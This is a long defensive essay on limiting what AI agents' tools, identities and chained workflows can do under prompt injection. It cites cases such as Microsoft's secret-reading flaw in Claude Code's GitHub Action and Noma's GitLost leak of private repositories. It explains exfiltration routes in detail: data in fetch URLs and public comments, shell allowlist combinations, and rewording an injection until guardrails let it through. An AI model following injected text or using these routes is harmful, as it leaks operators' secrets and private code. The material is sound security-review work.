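2. Write down the range of each argument. If the model supplies the argument, an attacker may choose any value the software accepts. If ordinary software fixes it, there is only one value. An instruction such as "use only for project files" doesn't narrow the range unless code enforces it.
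3. Note which identity each effect uses, and which effects use none.
4. Note what the tool returns to the model. The result may contain private data that another tool could send out, or untrusted content with new instructions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which needs protection from unauthorised reading and also delivers hostile text.
5. Decide whether the operator could undo the effect. A maintainer can correct a wrong label in seconds and may be able to restore a deleted table from a backup, but nobody can recall data that a stranger has already copied.

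Applied to four common tools, the procedure gives these results:

| Tool | Broad version | Narrow version | What an attacker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetcher | Requests any address the model writes | The model picks an entry from the operator's list of pages | Free text in addresses, internal pages, the attacker's own site |
| SQL tool | Runs any statement under the application's main account | Runs one fixed query for the logged-in customer's orders, under an account that can only read | Changes, deletions, other customers' data |
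| Shell with permitted commands | Runs any line that begins with a permitted command, on a machine with credentials and a network connection | Runs the project's tests, without arguments, in a disposable environment with no credentials or network | Secrets, outlets, lasting changes to the machine |
| Comment tool | Takes a repository, an issue number and a text | Takes only a text, and posts it on the issue that started the run | Every other destination |

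### Web fetcher

A web fetcher can send data out, even though its purpose is to bring back a page. To request a page, it sends the server the whole address, including any text after the host's name. If the agent has already read a private file, an injected instruction can make it write part of that file into an address on the attacker's site. The request needs no credential, and the site can answer with an ordinary page, so nothing looks wrong.

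Practically every web server accepts addresses of 2,000 characters, so an attacker needs about 700 requests to receive a one-megabyte file. A password or an access token fits into a single address.

A fetcher limited to approved hosts can still leak data and read untrusted content. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, points out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* that a request to an approved host can carry data in the address. Approving a host also means trusting the platform, he says, but not everything that people can write on it. Package installation poses a similar problem, because public package registries are often on the approved list. If the fetcher looks up a host's name before comparing it with the list, the name itself can also carry data to whoever runs the domain's name server.

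The fetcher can also read more than the public web. Its requests come from the machine it runs on, so it may reach internal pages that have no login because only the company's own network can open them. On a cloud machine, it may also reach the local address that provides the machine's credentials. If the fetcher checks only the first address, an approved site can redirect it to any of these.

The narrow version in the table removes nearly all of this. The agent can still choose which page to request, and with 1,000 pages on the list, each request conveys about 10 bits. Two requests can distinguish a million values, which is enough to encode a salary. But the attacker would have to see the requests as they arrive at hosts the operator picked, and usually can't. The narrow version also stops the agent from following links the operator didn't foresee, so it doesn't suit open-ended research.

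### SQL tool

Limiting what an SQL tool's database account can do is better than checking the text of each statement. A check might accept only statements that begin with SELECT, the SQL command for reading, but in many databases a SELECT can call a function that changes data. If the account has no right to change anything, the wording of the statement doesn't matter. The salaries tool would have been much less dangerous under such an account, although it could still have returned every salary to the model.

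A fixed query reduces what a tool can read, but if the model supplies the query's argument, the tool can still reach the whole table one row at a time. Suppose the query looks up an order by its number. An attacker can have the agent request one order after another, and at one per second it would read 100,000 orders in about 28 hours. If software instead takes the customer's identity from the login session, the model has no number to vary. Where the model does have to choose the number, a cap of 20 calls per run at least limits the loss from one run to 20 rows.

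### Shell with permitted commands

A shell is a program that runs the commands a user types. Coding agents often have one, and their operators usually restrict it with a list of permitted commands. The software that checks a command and the shell that runs it may interpret the same text differently. *ParseGap* (2026) found that all eight coding agents it examined pass the approved text to a system shell.

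Even if the check works perfectly, a reviewer has to judge the permissions together. Thakker's suggested policy for a coding agent permits the project's build, test, lint and format tools, commands that only read the version history, and edits to files in the repository. A test program runs the project's own files, which the agent may edit, so these two permissions together let an attacker run any code, even though each looks harmless alone.

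To find such combinations, the reviewer can list what each permitted command writes and what it treats as instructions, such as scripts, plug-ins and configuration files. If any command or tool can write something that another one executes, the list allows arbitrary code to run, and the reviewer should treat the tool as an unrestricted shell. Most lists that are useful for programming will fail this test, because programming requires both writing code and running it.

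Thakker's policy accounts for this by also requiring a disposable environment without credentials and blocking network access except to an internal package mirror and the hosts the project needs. These restrictions hold even when the attacker can run any code, as long as something outside the agent's control enforces them. The list of commands mainly prevents accidents and simple attacks.

General-purpose tools such as shells, code interpreters and programs that control a browser have the ambient authority of the account they run under, so code that an attacker runs through them can use every file, environment variable, network connection and stored login available to that account. Removing specialised tools does little while a shell remains. In one coding-agent session inventoried in *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026), the shell could still produce 5 of 10 kinds of effect,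 without counting any tool named for those effects.

Adding a narrow tool next to a broad one doesn't lower the limit on what an agent can do, and the agent may not even prefer the narrow tool. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites results from the ToolPrivBench benchmark, in which models often chose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would have worked, and did so more often after a temporary error. The operator has to remove the broad tool to gain anything from the narrow one.

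### Comment tool

The narrow comment tool's only remaining argument is the comment text, but the agent can still use it to send data out. On a public issue, anyone can read what the agent posts. A maintainer can delete the comment, but GitHub may already have emailed it to everyone who follows the issue.

As with the GitHub credentials compared earlier, the possible harm depends on what the agent can read. If it can read only public issues, the worst outcome is an embarrassing or misleading comment in the project's name. If it can read private code, a fixed destination barely protects that code.

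An operator who needs a tighter limit can restrict the model to ten prepared replies. Each comment can then carry only slightly more than three bits of information, and no attacker can write text in the project's name. But the agent can no longer ask users about the specific faults they reported, which may be most of its value.

### The reading tool in Claude Code's GitHub Action

In June 2026, Microsoft published an analysis of how a reading tool in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could reach secrets. The Action runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a GitHub workflow, where it can review proposed changes or answer issues. The machine running the workflow often holds secrets in environment variables, including the API key that the agent's model use is billed to.

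Anthropic had foreseen part of the danger. When people without write access could start the workflow, the software automatically removed secrets from the environment variables of commands that the agent ran through its shell tool. It could also run those commands in a sandbox, which restricts their access to the rest of the machine. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the agent's main process, which still had the secrets in its environment variables. Linux presents those variables as a file that the process can read.

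Microsoft's researchers showed in a test workflow that hostile text in an issue could make the agent read that file and reveal the key. Depending on the workflow, the key could leak through a web request, a comment or a public log. GitHub's scanner for exposed keys missed the key because it looks for known patterns and the agent had altered the key.

The researchers reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. The reading tool no longer opens certain sensitive system files. This closes the route that Microsoft found, but because the fix blocks only listed files, a secret in another file that the process can open may still be readable. Operators therefore have good reason to keep valuable secrets out of such a workflow even after updating.

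The procedure above would have led to the question of what the reading tool could open. The tool takes a file path as its argument and could open any file its process could, and that process belonged to a job with secrets. The restrictions on the shell were correct, but they didn't apply to the reading tool.

The researchers first had an AI model probe the running system without its source code, and after an hour it had produced nothing useful. They then gave the model the code and directed its work, and found the flaw, a gap between the two tools. An hour is a short test, but a test that finds nothing is poor evidence that a tool is harmless, as is a clean log.

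### Measurements of MCP servers

Several studies have tried to measure how common excessive permissions are among MCP servers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 servers for sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions, such as starting another program, in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613 (24%).

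A server that reports the weather has to use the network, so these figures don't measure excess privilege. The excess comes more from how the servers run. Li and colleagues explain that an MCP server typically runs on the user's machine with little or no isolation, whereas a phone's operating system checks each app's permissions separately. An attacker who managed to run code in one of the 1,949 servers where the scan found no file functions could therefore still open the user's files in many cases.

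Shi and colleagues came closer to measuring hidden capability by comparing tools' descriptions with their code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 17,030 of these tools had both a description and code to compare. A language model judged each pair twice, once with a prompt to confirm that they matched and once with a prompt to find a mismatch. If the answers differed, they used a further prompt to decide. The method flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the extracted tools, and 775 servers (35%) had at least one flagged tool.

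The method flagged 11% of the tools with a description, but the true share of mismatches is probably somewhat higher. When people checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand, they found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. There were about 15,000 unflagged tools, so the same miss rate would mean nearly 400 more mismatches. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the share to around 13%.

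Most of these mismatches don't make a tool more dangerous. The largest group, at 35.4%, are tools that do less than their developers advertised, which is usually just a nuisance unless the missing function is a safeguard. One tool for placing orders on a financial exchange was supposed to ask the user for confirmation, but its code placed the order without asking. The more relevant figure for working out the most a tool can do is the 24.8% of mismatches, or about 470 tools, with side effects that the description left out, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere.

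The potential for harm also seems to be growing. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

MCP lets developers annotate a tool, for example as read-only or destructive, but the annotations are optional. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of their tools lacked such annotations. The figure was 41.5% in a hand-picked sample, so studies of well-known servers probably underestimate how often annotations are missing. An annotation is also only the developer's own statement about the tool, and it doesn't restrict what the code can do.

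### Reconstructing what tools really do

An operator with dozens of tools will want software to do some of this work. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a program that checks MCP servers for capabilities such as writing files or running commands. It searches a server's source code for patterns that suggest these capabilities, and it can also run the server in a sandbox, send it hostile input and record what it does. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the sandbox runs flagged all of them, but the code search flagged only the two written in Python because it can't analyse JavaScript.

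That result is weaker than it looks. Five servers with different flaws received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, which suggests that the program was reacting more to behaviour they shared than to the flaws. The test also included no harmless servers, so it did not measure the rate of false alarms.

AgenTRIM goes further and reconstructs an agent's whole set of tools before anyone deploys it. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, describe the process, which works as follows:

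1. A program starts at the agent's main file and follows every import and configuration file to list possible tools. If the code isn't available, it uses the agent's own list.
2. For each possible tool, a language model writes a request that should make the agent use it. The agent runs in a controlled environment, and a recording of the run shows whether the tool exists, what went in and what came out.
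3. The language model writes a new description from the recorded behaviour and discards the developer's version.
4. The model suggests tools that the code search may have missed, and AgenTRIM tests these in the same way.
5. Each confirmed tool gets a label of high or low risk. By default, tools that make lasting changes outside the agent are high-risk and tools that only read are low-risk.

Betser and colleagues tested this on 500 agents, each with tools chosen at random from a pool of 20. AgenTRIM found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. Replacing the descriptions also improves security, because a hostile developer can hide instructions to the model in the originals. In one set of tests with such descriptions, no attack worked after AgenTRIM rewrote the text.

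The 99.7% shows that AgenTRIM is good at finding which tools an agent has. It doesn't measure whether the new descriptions cover everything those tools can do, and the method gives reason to doubt that they do. A recording of a normal request to a file reader would show the tool opening a project file, but not that it can also open the file with the process's secrets, because nobody asked for that file. Recorded behaviour gives only a lower bound on what a tool can do, so an operator can't rely on it to work out the most the tool could do across all possible arguments.

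The default risk labels also need correcting. A web fetcher is labelled low-risk because it only reads, but its requests can carry data out. This matters at runtime because AgenTRIM's per-step filter keeps low-risk tools available during ordinary reading steps, and its per-call check covers only high-risk tools. Operators can change the labels and should mark as high-risk every tool that sends a model-written address or message.

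*Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that source code can't show which access controls a server enforces once configured and deployed. A reviewer can use AgenTRIM's inventory to find forgotten tools, take the range of each argument from the code, and check the identity and network access on the running system. Where the results differ, the reviewer should use the highest limit until someone explains why.

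## Adding up the whole chain

A reviewer could work out the most that each identity and tool in a deployment can do, find each one acceptable, and still approve a system that leaks private code. Permission to read private repositories does no harm if the agent can't send anything out, and permission to comment on public issues does little harm if the agent can read only public data, but an agent with both permissions can publish the private code.

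Other permissions combine in similar ways. The coding agent with a list of permitted commands could run any code because it could both edit files and run tests. An agent that can set a label can also start any workflow that the label triggers. In each case the harm takes two abilities, so a reviewer who checks one permission at a time will miss it. Twenty permissions form 190 pairs, and some harms take three or four permissions in sequence, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical. It is easier to follow an attacker's influence from one component to the next.

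### Where authority comes from and where content goes

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate graphs of a deployment, each a set of points joined by arrows. The authority graph (their "principal and delegation graph") records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the human user through the operator, the main agent and any sub-agents to the services behind the tools. In a well-built system, authority can only narrow along the way, a property called attenuation. The content graph (their "information and provenance graph") records where text came from and where it can flow. It includes the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, stored memory, tool results and final destinations.

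The two graphs can point in opposite directions. Suppose a main agent with many permissions sends a sub-agent to read a web page and lets it do nothing but fetch that page. The authority graph shows no problem, but the sub-agent returns a summary, which the main agent reads while holding all of its own permissions. A stranger's text has now travelled up to the most powerful agent in the system, so narrowing the authority at each step down did not protect the agent at the top.

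Services such as the email inbox in the previous section appear in both the authority graph and the content graph. Surapani and colleagues argue that each tool-call decision should use both. The authority graph shows what the agent may do, and the content graph shows whether the text that prompted the call was allowed to trigger it. After reviewing 89 sources, they identify two main gaps in current systems: enforcement while the agent runs, and "aggregation bounds", or limits on what separately permitted actions can add up to. An operator can estimate that total before deployment by overlaying the two graphs.

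### Marking what an attacker can reach

The operator starts with a list of the agents, tools, identities and workflows, and of every place where one of them can leave something that another reads. Such places include files, shared memory, issue threads and message queues. The procedure is then:

1. Mark every source that someone outside the operator's control can write to.
2. Mark each agent that reads a marked source as steerable.
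3. Add everything that the agent's identities and tools can do, using the limits already worked out for each.
4. Mark whatever the agent can write or start, including its output, shared memory, files and triggers.
5. Mark as steerable any workflow that those triggers start and any program that executes a marked file, and add what they can do as well.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until a round marks nothing new.
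7. List the reads, writes and outlets of everything that is steerable.

In symbols, let T₀ be the content that outsiders can write. Let S(T) be the agents and programs that content T can steer, and W(S) everything that those agents and programs can write or start. Each round computes:

Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ ∪ W(S(Tₖ))

The loop only adds marks and never removes them, so with a fixed list of components it eventually ends, as the loop for identities does. The result is the same whatever order the operator works in. If an agent could create other agents or accounts, the operator can treat them all as a single imaginary component, as with Zhang's users.

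Deciding whether to mark ordinary programs takes some judgement. A script that copies issues into a spreadsheet doesn't follow instructions in them, but the spreadsheet now contains strangers' text, so the operator should mark the spreadsheet but not the script. A program that can only output one of five fixed labels can't pass instructions on, so the marking stops there unless a label triggers an action.

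The list in step 7 doesn't yet show which private data can reach which outlet. To find out, the operator repeats the marking, starting from the private data: every agent that can read it, everything those agents can write, everyone who reads that, and so on. This time the marking has to pass through all agents, including those that no attacker can steer. A reporting agent might copy customers' names into a shared file every night as part of its job, and a steerable agent might then read the file. A leak is possible wherever private data can reach a steerable agent that has an outlet.

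### The GitLost disclosure

*GitLost* (Levi, Noma, 6 July 2026) describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. A team describes a job in plain language, and GitHub's software turns the description into a GitHub Actions workflow in which an agent based on Claude or GitHub Copilot does the work. The attacked workflow started whenever an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, public and private.

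Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting, and filed it in a public repository. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README file (a project's introductory page) from the public repository and from a private one, and posted both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers tried variations until a small change of wording got past them.

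The marking procedure lets a reviewer find the leak without having to find that wording. Strangers can write the title and body, so the agent is marked as steerable in the first round. It can read every repository in the organisation and comment in public. Nothing else in the workflow Levi describes reads the comment, so the marking ends there. The list of reads then includes all the private repositories, and the list of outlets includes a public comment.

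The workflow waited for an issue to be assigned, and an automation assigned the stranger's issue along with the others. A reviewer could easily miss this, because outsiders normally can't assign issues, so the trigger appears to be under the maintainers' control. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the problem to a mismatch between where the agent has permissions and where its inputs come from, which is a mismatch between the authority graph and the content graph.

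Noma sells security products for agents, and it ran the demonstration in its own test repositories. The result shows what this configuration permits, but not how many organisations use it. The configuration is not the default, because a workflow can read other repositories only if someone gives it a personal access token that covers them, according to GitHub's FAQ.

GitHub has said little publicly about the flaw. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the company knew Noma planned to publish but did not reply to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Noma had proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, and GitHub had not added it when The Next Web's article appeared. The article also says the flaw has no code fix. That is fair for the model, which may always follow some hostile issue, but an operator can close this leak by changing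 what the agent can read.

GitHub leaves that decision to the operator. On the product's project page, *gh aw*, GitHub describes read-only access as the default but tells workflow authors to review permissions, tools and network access before deployment. GitHub has since made the product generally available. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), its protections don't cover write permissions a team grants directly or custom jobs it adds.

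### Counting what is exposed

Suppose an organisation has one public repository and 40 private ones, and runs a workflow like the one in GitLost. All figures for this organisation are invented. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Noma's advice includes restricting the agent's permissions to what it needs and limiting what it can disclose in public. The organisation can do either or both.

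| What the agent can read | Public comments | Private repositories it can read | Private repositories exposed | Can publish text in the organisation's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 repositories | Yes | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| The current repository only | Yes | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| All 41 repositories | No | 40 | 0 | No |
| The current repository only | No | 0 | 0 | No |

Limiting the agent to the current repository reduces the number of exposed private repositories from 40 to 0. An attacker can still make the agent post a false statement or a link to a fake download. Also removing the agent's ability to comment publicly prevents that, but then it can't answer the person who filed the issue. It could still send a summary to the maintainers, who would have to remember that a stranger may have written part of it.

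Removing only the agent's ability to comment also brings the count to 0, but the agent can still read 40 private repositories. All of them become exposed again as soon as someone gives it a web fetcher or another way to send data out. The count is also correct only if the reviewer has found every existing outlet. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that an agent could upload secrets to the web or encode them in public issues, pull requests and comments.

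A limit of one comment per run would slow the copying of whole repositories, but a single comment or web address can still hold a password or an access key.

The count of zero for the current repository also depends on how the operator sets the limit. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes a setting that restricts the agent's GitHub tools to all repositories the token covers, to public ones, or to the current one. Choosing the current repository doesn't change the token, which in this example still covers all 41. An agent that finds the token and uses it directly through a shell can therefore reach the other 40. The operator can avoid this by replacing the personal token with the automatic GITHUB_TOKEN, which covers only the workflow's own repository.

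The operator can also restrict whose text the agent sees. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, shows a sorting workflow that reads only approved content from one repository. With such a filter, the operator doesn't need to mark unapproved issues as a source for that agent. Like lockdown mode, the filter doesn't suit an agent that has to answer strangers.

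### Adding a second workflow

Now suppose the organisation has limited the sorting agent to the current repository, so that it can still comment publicly but no private repository is exposed. The organisation then adds a coding agent to the same public repository. When the sorting agent decides that an issue describes a real fault, it writes a short work order and sets a label that starts the coding agent. The coding agent reads the work order and fixes the fault, using a token that can change the repository's code.

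A stranger can steer the sorting agent and so can influence every word of the work orders it writes for the coding agent. The team might still consider this safe because the coding agent reads only those work orders, which come from the team's own agent, and never a stranger's issue.

*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in automated build systems, notes that agents in these systems hold a token with access to the repository and can, in some configurations, trigger further workflows. On GitHub, whether they can do so depends partly on the token. A label set under the automatic GITHUB_TOKEN doesn't start another workflow, but one set under a personal or App token does. This section assumes that the sorting agent sets its labels under an App token.

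Three more assumptions complete the example. The coding agent's changes can enter the main version of the code without review. A release workflow publishes each new version as a software package. Every build in 12 of the 40 private repositories installs the newest version of that package.

| Round | Newly steerable | How the attacker's influence arrives | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
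| 1 | Sorting agent | It reads a stranger's issue | Comments, labels and work orders |
| 2 | Coding agent | The label starts it, and it reads the work order | Changes to the public repository's code |
| 3 | Release workflow | It builds the changed code | A hostile package under the organisation's name |
| 4 | Builds in 12 private repositories | They install the package and run its code | The code and secrets in those repositories, with a network connection to send them out |

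The number of exposed private repositories has risen from 0 to 12, although neither agent can read any of them. The access belongs to ordinary build jobs that may be years older than the agents, so a reviewer who checked only the agents' permissions would miss it.

The remaining dangers depend on where the organisation breaks the chain. If the 12 private repositories stop installing new versions automatically, no private code is exposed, but the attacker can still publish a hostile package to everyone else who uses it. If the coding agent can only propose changes and a maintainer has to accept them, both dangers disappear as long as the maintainer notices a hostile change. Having a maintainer set the label would achieve less, because the attacker would no longer control when the coding agent starts but would still write part of what it reads.

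### Measuring how far permissions reach

The marking procedure treats every connection alike, so it doesn't help a company with hundreds of connections decide which to examine first. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to measure each connection. Its "least autonomy" extends least privilege to the permissions of every other agent that an agent can influence.

He begins with a distance between two actions. The company is a tree, with the whole company at the root, then divisions, departments and teams, and individual resources at the ends of the branches. For actions on two different resources, the distance is:

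d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the number of levels between the root and the smallest unit that contains both resources. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2, based on the sensitivity of the more sensitive resource and of the units above it. Moving the common unit up one level quadruples the distance, so F can change the order within a level but never outweigh a whole level.

In Parisel's example, one action concerns bank transfers in Finance and another concerns a release manifest (a list of what goes into a software release) in Engineering. Both departments belong to Operations, one level below the root, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. If the two resources share only the company itself, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. One limitation Parisel lists is that two actions on the same resource have distance 0, even if one reads it and the other deletes it.

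The influence graph then has an arrow from agent U to agent V under two conditions. First, U can write something V can read, or the two can exchange messages. Second, the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. For agents that exchange messages, the distance between any of their actions counts. Parisel treats message channels as two-way because even an agent that only receives tasks usually returns results, which can contain an injection. His example sets θ at 0.21875, the distance between the most sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering.

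An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. In the example, one agent can write to bank transfers and to a queue of signing approvals, which are both in Finance and about 0.055 apart. A second agent reads that queue and can also read the release manifest in Engineering. Including the second agent's actions raises the first agent's largest distance to about 0.219, about four times as much. The company also sets a budget, 0.5 in the example, which the largest distance in any agent's effective autonomy may not exceed.

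Parisel then looks for pairs of agents that could get round a control together. He calls this collusion, although neither agent needs to intend it and an injection in one of them could be enough. A pair fails if it meets any of these conditions:

- **Authorisation composition:** U can approve V's access to something and can also influence V. U can then open the gate and steer the agent that goes through it.
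- **Decision manipulation:** U can approve V's access, and V can influence U. In the example, an agent that wants a release also writes the evidence read by the agent that decides on it.
- **Cross-domain exposure:** U can influence V, and their effective autonomy extends into two areas that company policy keeps apart, such as payments and production systems.

A system satisfies least autonomy if every agent stays within the budget, the company has explicitly authorised every arrow, and no pair meets a collusion condition.

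The calculation takes little computing time. With n agents that have at most m actions each, the program compares up to n(n − 1)m² pairs of actions. For 50 agents with 200 actions each, that is up to 98 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds or minutes. Finding all the paths takes at most on the order of n³ steps, or 125,000 here. Preparing the inputs is likely to take longer, because someone has to draw the tree, rate the resources, and record who can approve what. Parisel's results depend on those inputs, and he leaves methods for checking them to others.

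Suppose the organisation in the GitLost configuration is the root, with repositories one level down and issues and files below them. If F is 1.75 for private files, a public comment and a private file are 0.875 apart. An agent that can post the comment and read the file exceeds the budget of 0.5, so Parisel's test would have flagged it. But files in two different private repositories are also 0.875 apart, so the distance doesn't distinguish a combination that can publish private code from one that can only move it around inside the organisation.

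The threshold can also hide the start of a chain. Suppose the operator adds the outsider to the influence graph as an agent, and the sorting agent can read only the current repository. Everything the outsider can write and the sorting agent can read is then inside one public repository. With F at 1, the largest distance is 1/8, or 0.125, which is below θ. The arrow from the outsider to the sorting agent disappears, and so does every path from the outsider to the coding agent and the 12 private repositories. An operator who wants a worst-case limit should therefore set θ to zero, which keeps an arrow wherever one agent can write something another can read, and use the distances only to decide what to review first.

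### Whether the analysis flags too much

Both methods make the severe assumption that once an agent reads one hostile sentence, it will do whatever the attacker wants, and so will every agent that reads its output. In a company whose agents share a ticket system or a chat channel, a review based on this assumption could flag nearly everything, which wouldn't help anyone choose what to fix.

A simple random model suggests that this danger is real. If each steerable agent's output reaches an average of two other agents, chosen at random from a large number, an attack that steers one agent has about an 80% chance of spreading widely. When it does, it reaches about 80% of all the agents. If the average is only half an agent, the attack reaches about two agents in total, including the first. Attacks can spread widely once the average passes one. Real deployments aren't random, and a shared ticket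 system may connect dozens of agents at once. But the model shows how adding a few connections can extend an attack from a few agents to most of them, and why removing a few can prevent this.

Attacks also fail more often in practice than the marking assumes. If an injection succeeded against the sorting agent 10% of the time, and the resulting work order succeeded against the coding agent equally often, only 1% of attempts would get through both. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, an attacker who filed 100 issues would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. The last two steps in the example add little protection, because the release workflow and the private builds are ordinary software that runs whatever it receives.

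Parisel answers the objection by limiting his claims. He presents effective autonomy as a worst-case screen, in which a positive result is a reason to review a configuration, not proof that one agent can command another or that an attack would work end to end. The threshold is meant to keep the list to high-impact connections, but in doing so it can drop arrows that an attacker needs. He also concedes that the model can err in either direction because it ignores timing, conditional approvals and the order of actions.

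Parisel's paper contains no field test. The worked example is an invented company with ten agents, six of which exceed the budget or belong to a colluding pair. He designed the agents to illustrate particular outcomes, so that proportion can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a real company would get. He leaves the precision of the screening and the choice of suitable values for the threshold and budget to future work.

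The objection is stronger against a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" than against a count. In the invented organisation, the sorting agent is steerable whether it can read 41 repositories or one, so a list of steerable agents would be the same either way. But limiting it to one would cut the number of exposed private repositories from 40 to 0. An operator who finds nearly everything marked can remove each connection from the model in turn, repeat the count, and start the real changes with the connection whose removal reduces the harm most. For 100 connections, that means running a fast calculation 100 times.

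A missing connection is more serious than an extra one. If the operator forgets that the private repositories install the public package, the marking stops at the release workflow and the count stays at 0. The result is an upper limit only for the components and connections on the map.

### Comparison with attack graphs

Network defenders have a related method, the attack graph, which shows how an intruder could move through a network by a series of exploits (ways of taking advantage of particular flaws). Each exploit has preconditions, such as a vulnerable program on a machine the intruder can already contact, and it gives the intruder a new ability, such as running commands on that machine. The analysis adds the new ability only if all the preconditions hold, then checks whether it makes further exploits possible. In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik described a version that could handle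 larger networks. They kept the calculation manageable by assuming that an intruder never loses an ability once gained. The marking procedure above makes the same assumption.

Parisel notes that the arrows in attack graphs are based on explicit preconditions and changes of state, while his own arrows combine permissions with distances. A path through an attack graph is therefore better evidence that an attack would work. But an attack graph contains only the exploits that someone has described, and prompt injection doesn't fit that format well because it has no vulnerable version number to look up and the attacker can always try another wording.

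An operator can combine the two approaches by assuming that hostile text always succeeds against a model, and writing down the preconditions for every step that ordinary software performs. In the invented organisation, the label starts the coding agent only if the sorting agent sets it under a personal or App token. The release workflow publishes a change only if the change reaches the main branch, and a private build runs it only if that build installs the new package. The operator can check each precondition in the settings and delete the arrow if it fails. An operator shouldn't delete an arrow just because a model refused a few test injections.

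## Which combinations of access to rule out

Working out the most a chain can do produces a list of reads, writes and outlets an attacker could use. Someone then has to decide which are unacceptable. Two short rules give a quick first answer by ruling out certain combinations of abilities.

### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs a way to get the instruction in, data within the agent's reach and a way to send it out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model follows the injected instruction.

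A single tool can supply all three kinds of access. An email tool, for example, reads an inbox that anyone can write to and that contains password-reset messages, and it can usually send mail too. GitHub's MCP server also combined all three in the attack of May 2025, as did the agent in GitLost.

Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability, including ChatGPT and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But no vendor can do that for a user who combines tools from several companies. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes such a case, which Snyk Labs had reported. One tool server fetched web pages and another converted files, including local ones, to a simple text format. Instructions hidden on a page could make the agent read a local file through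 the second server and send it out through the first, even though each call looked valid on its own.

People don't always mean the same three properties by "trifecta". Willison's original version covers only data theft, but according to TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'*, some experts include the power to alter other systems, such as databases or network devices.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

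Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers changes as well as theft. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, the text the model takes as input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

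Meta modeled its rule on one from Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. *Chromium Docs*, as quoted by Willison (2025), allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A Chromium engineer can often comply by choosing a safer language, but an agent's operator has no equivalent option because no available model handles hostile text safely. If applied strictly to agents, Chromium's rule would therefore force the operator to choose between untrusted input and high privilege. Meta's version is more permissive because it splits privilege into [B] and [C] and lets an agent that reads untrusted input keep one of them.

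### The email assistant in three configurations

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an invented assistant that summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. In the example attack, a spam message contains instructions for the bot to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Limiting the bot to any one of the three permitted pairs would stop this.

| Pair | Meta's restriction | What the user gives up | What can still go wrong |
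|---|---|---|---|
| [BC] | The bot processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from new customers, job applicants and other strangers | A friend forwards a stranger's text, or an attacker takes over the friend's account |
| [AC] | The bot has no sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment | The inbox, and with it most of the bot's purpose | An attacker controls what the bot writes and sends |
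| [AB] | The bot sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to strangers | False summaries, and hostile mail to the trusted recipients |

[AB] is probably the most useful combination for an ordinary inbox, but of its two versions, the one that lets the bot write to trusted recipients without a check is weaker. An injection can still make the bot send phishing messages to the user's friends, which Meta mentions as a possible attack. The restriction also has to cover more than the sending tool. If the bot can create a forwarding rule, or if its summaries load images from addresses it wrote itself, data can leave without any new email.

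[AC] barely works for email. A commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* asks how an agent can tell spam from private mail when both arrive in the same inbox. The inbox tool supplies untrusted input [A] and private data [B] together, so removing either one means filtering individual messages before the model sees them.

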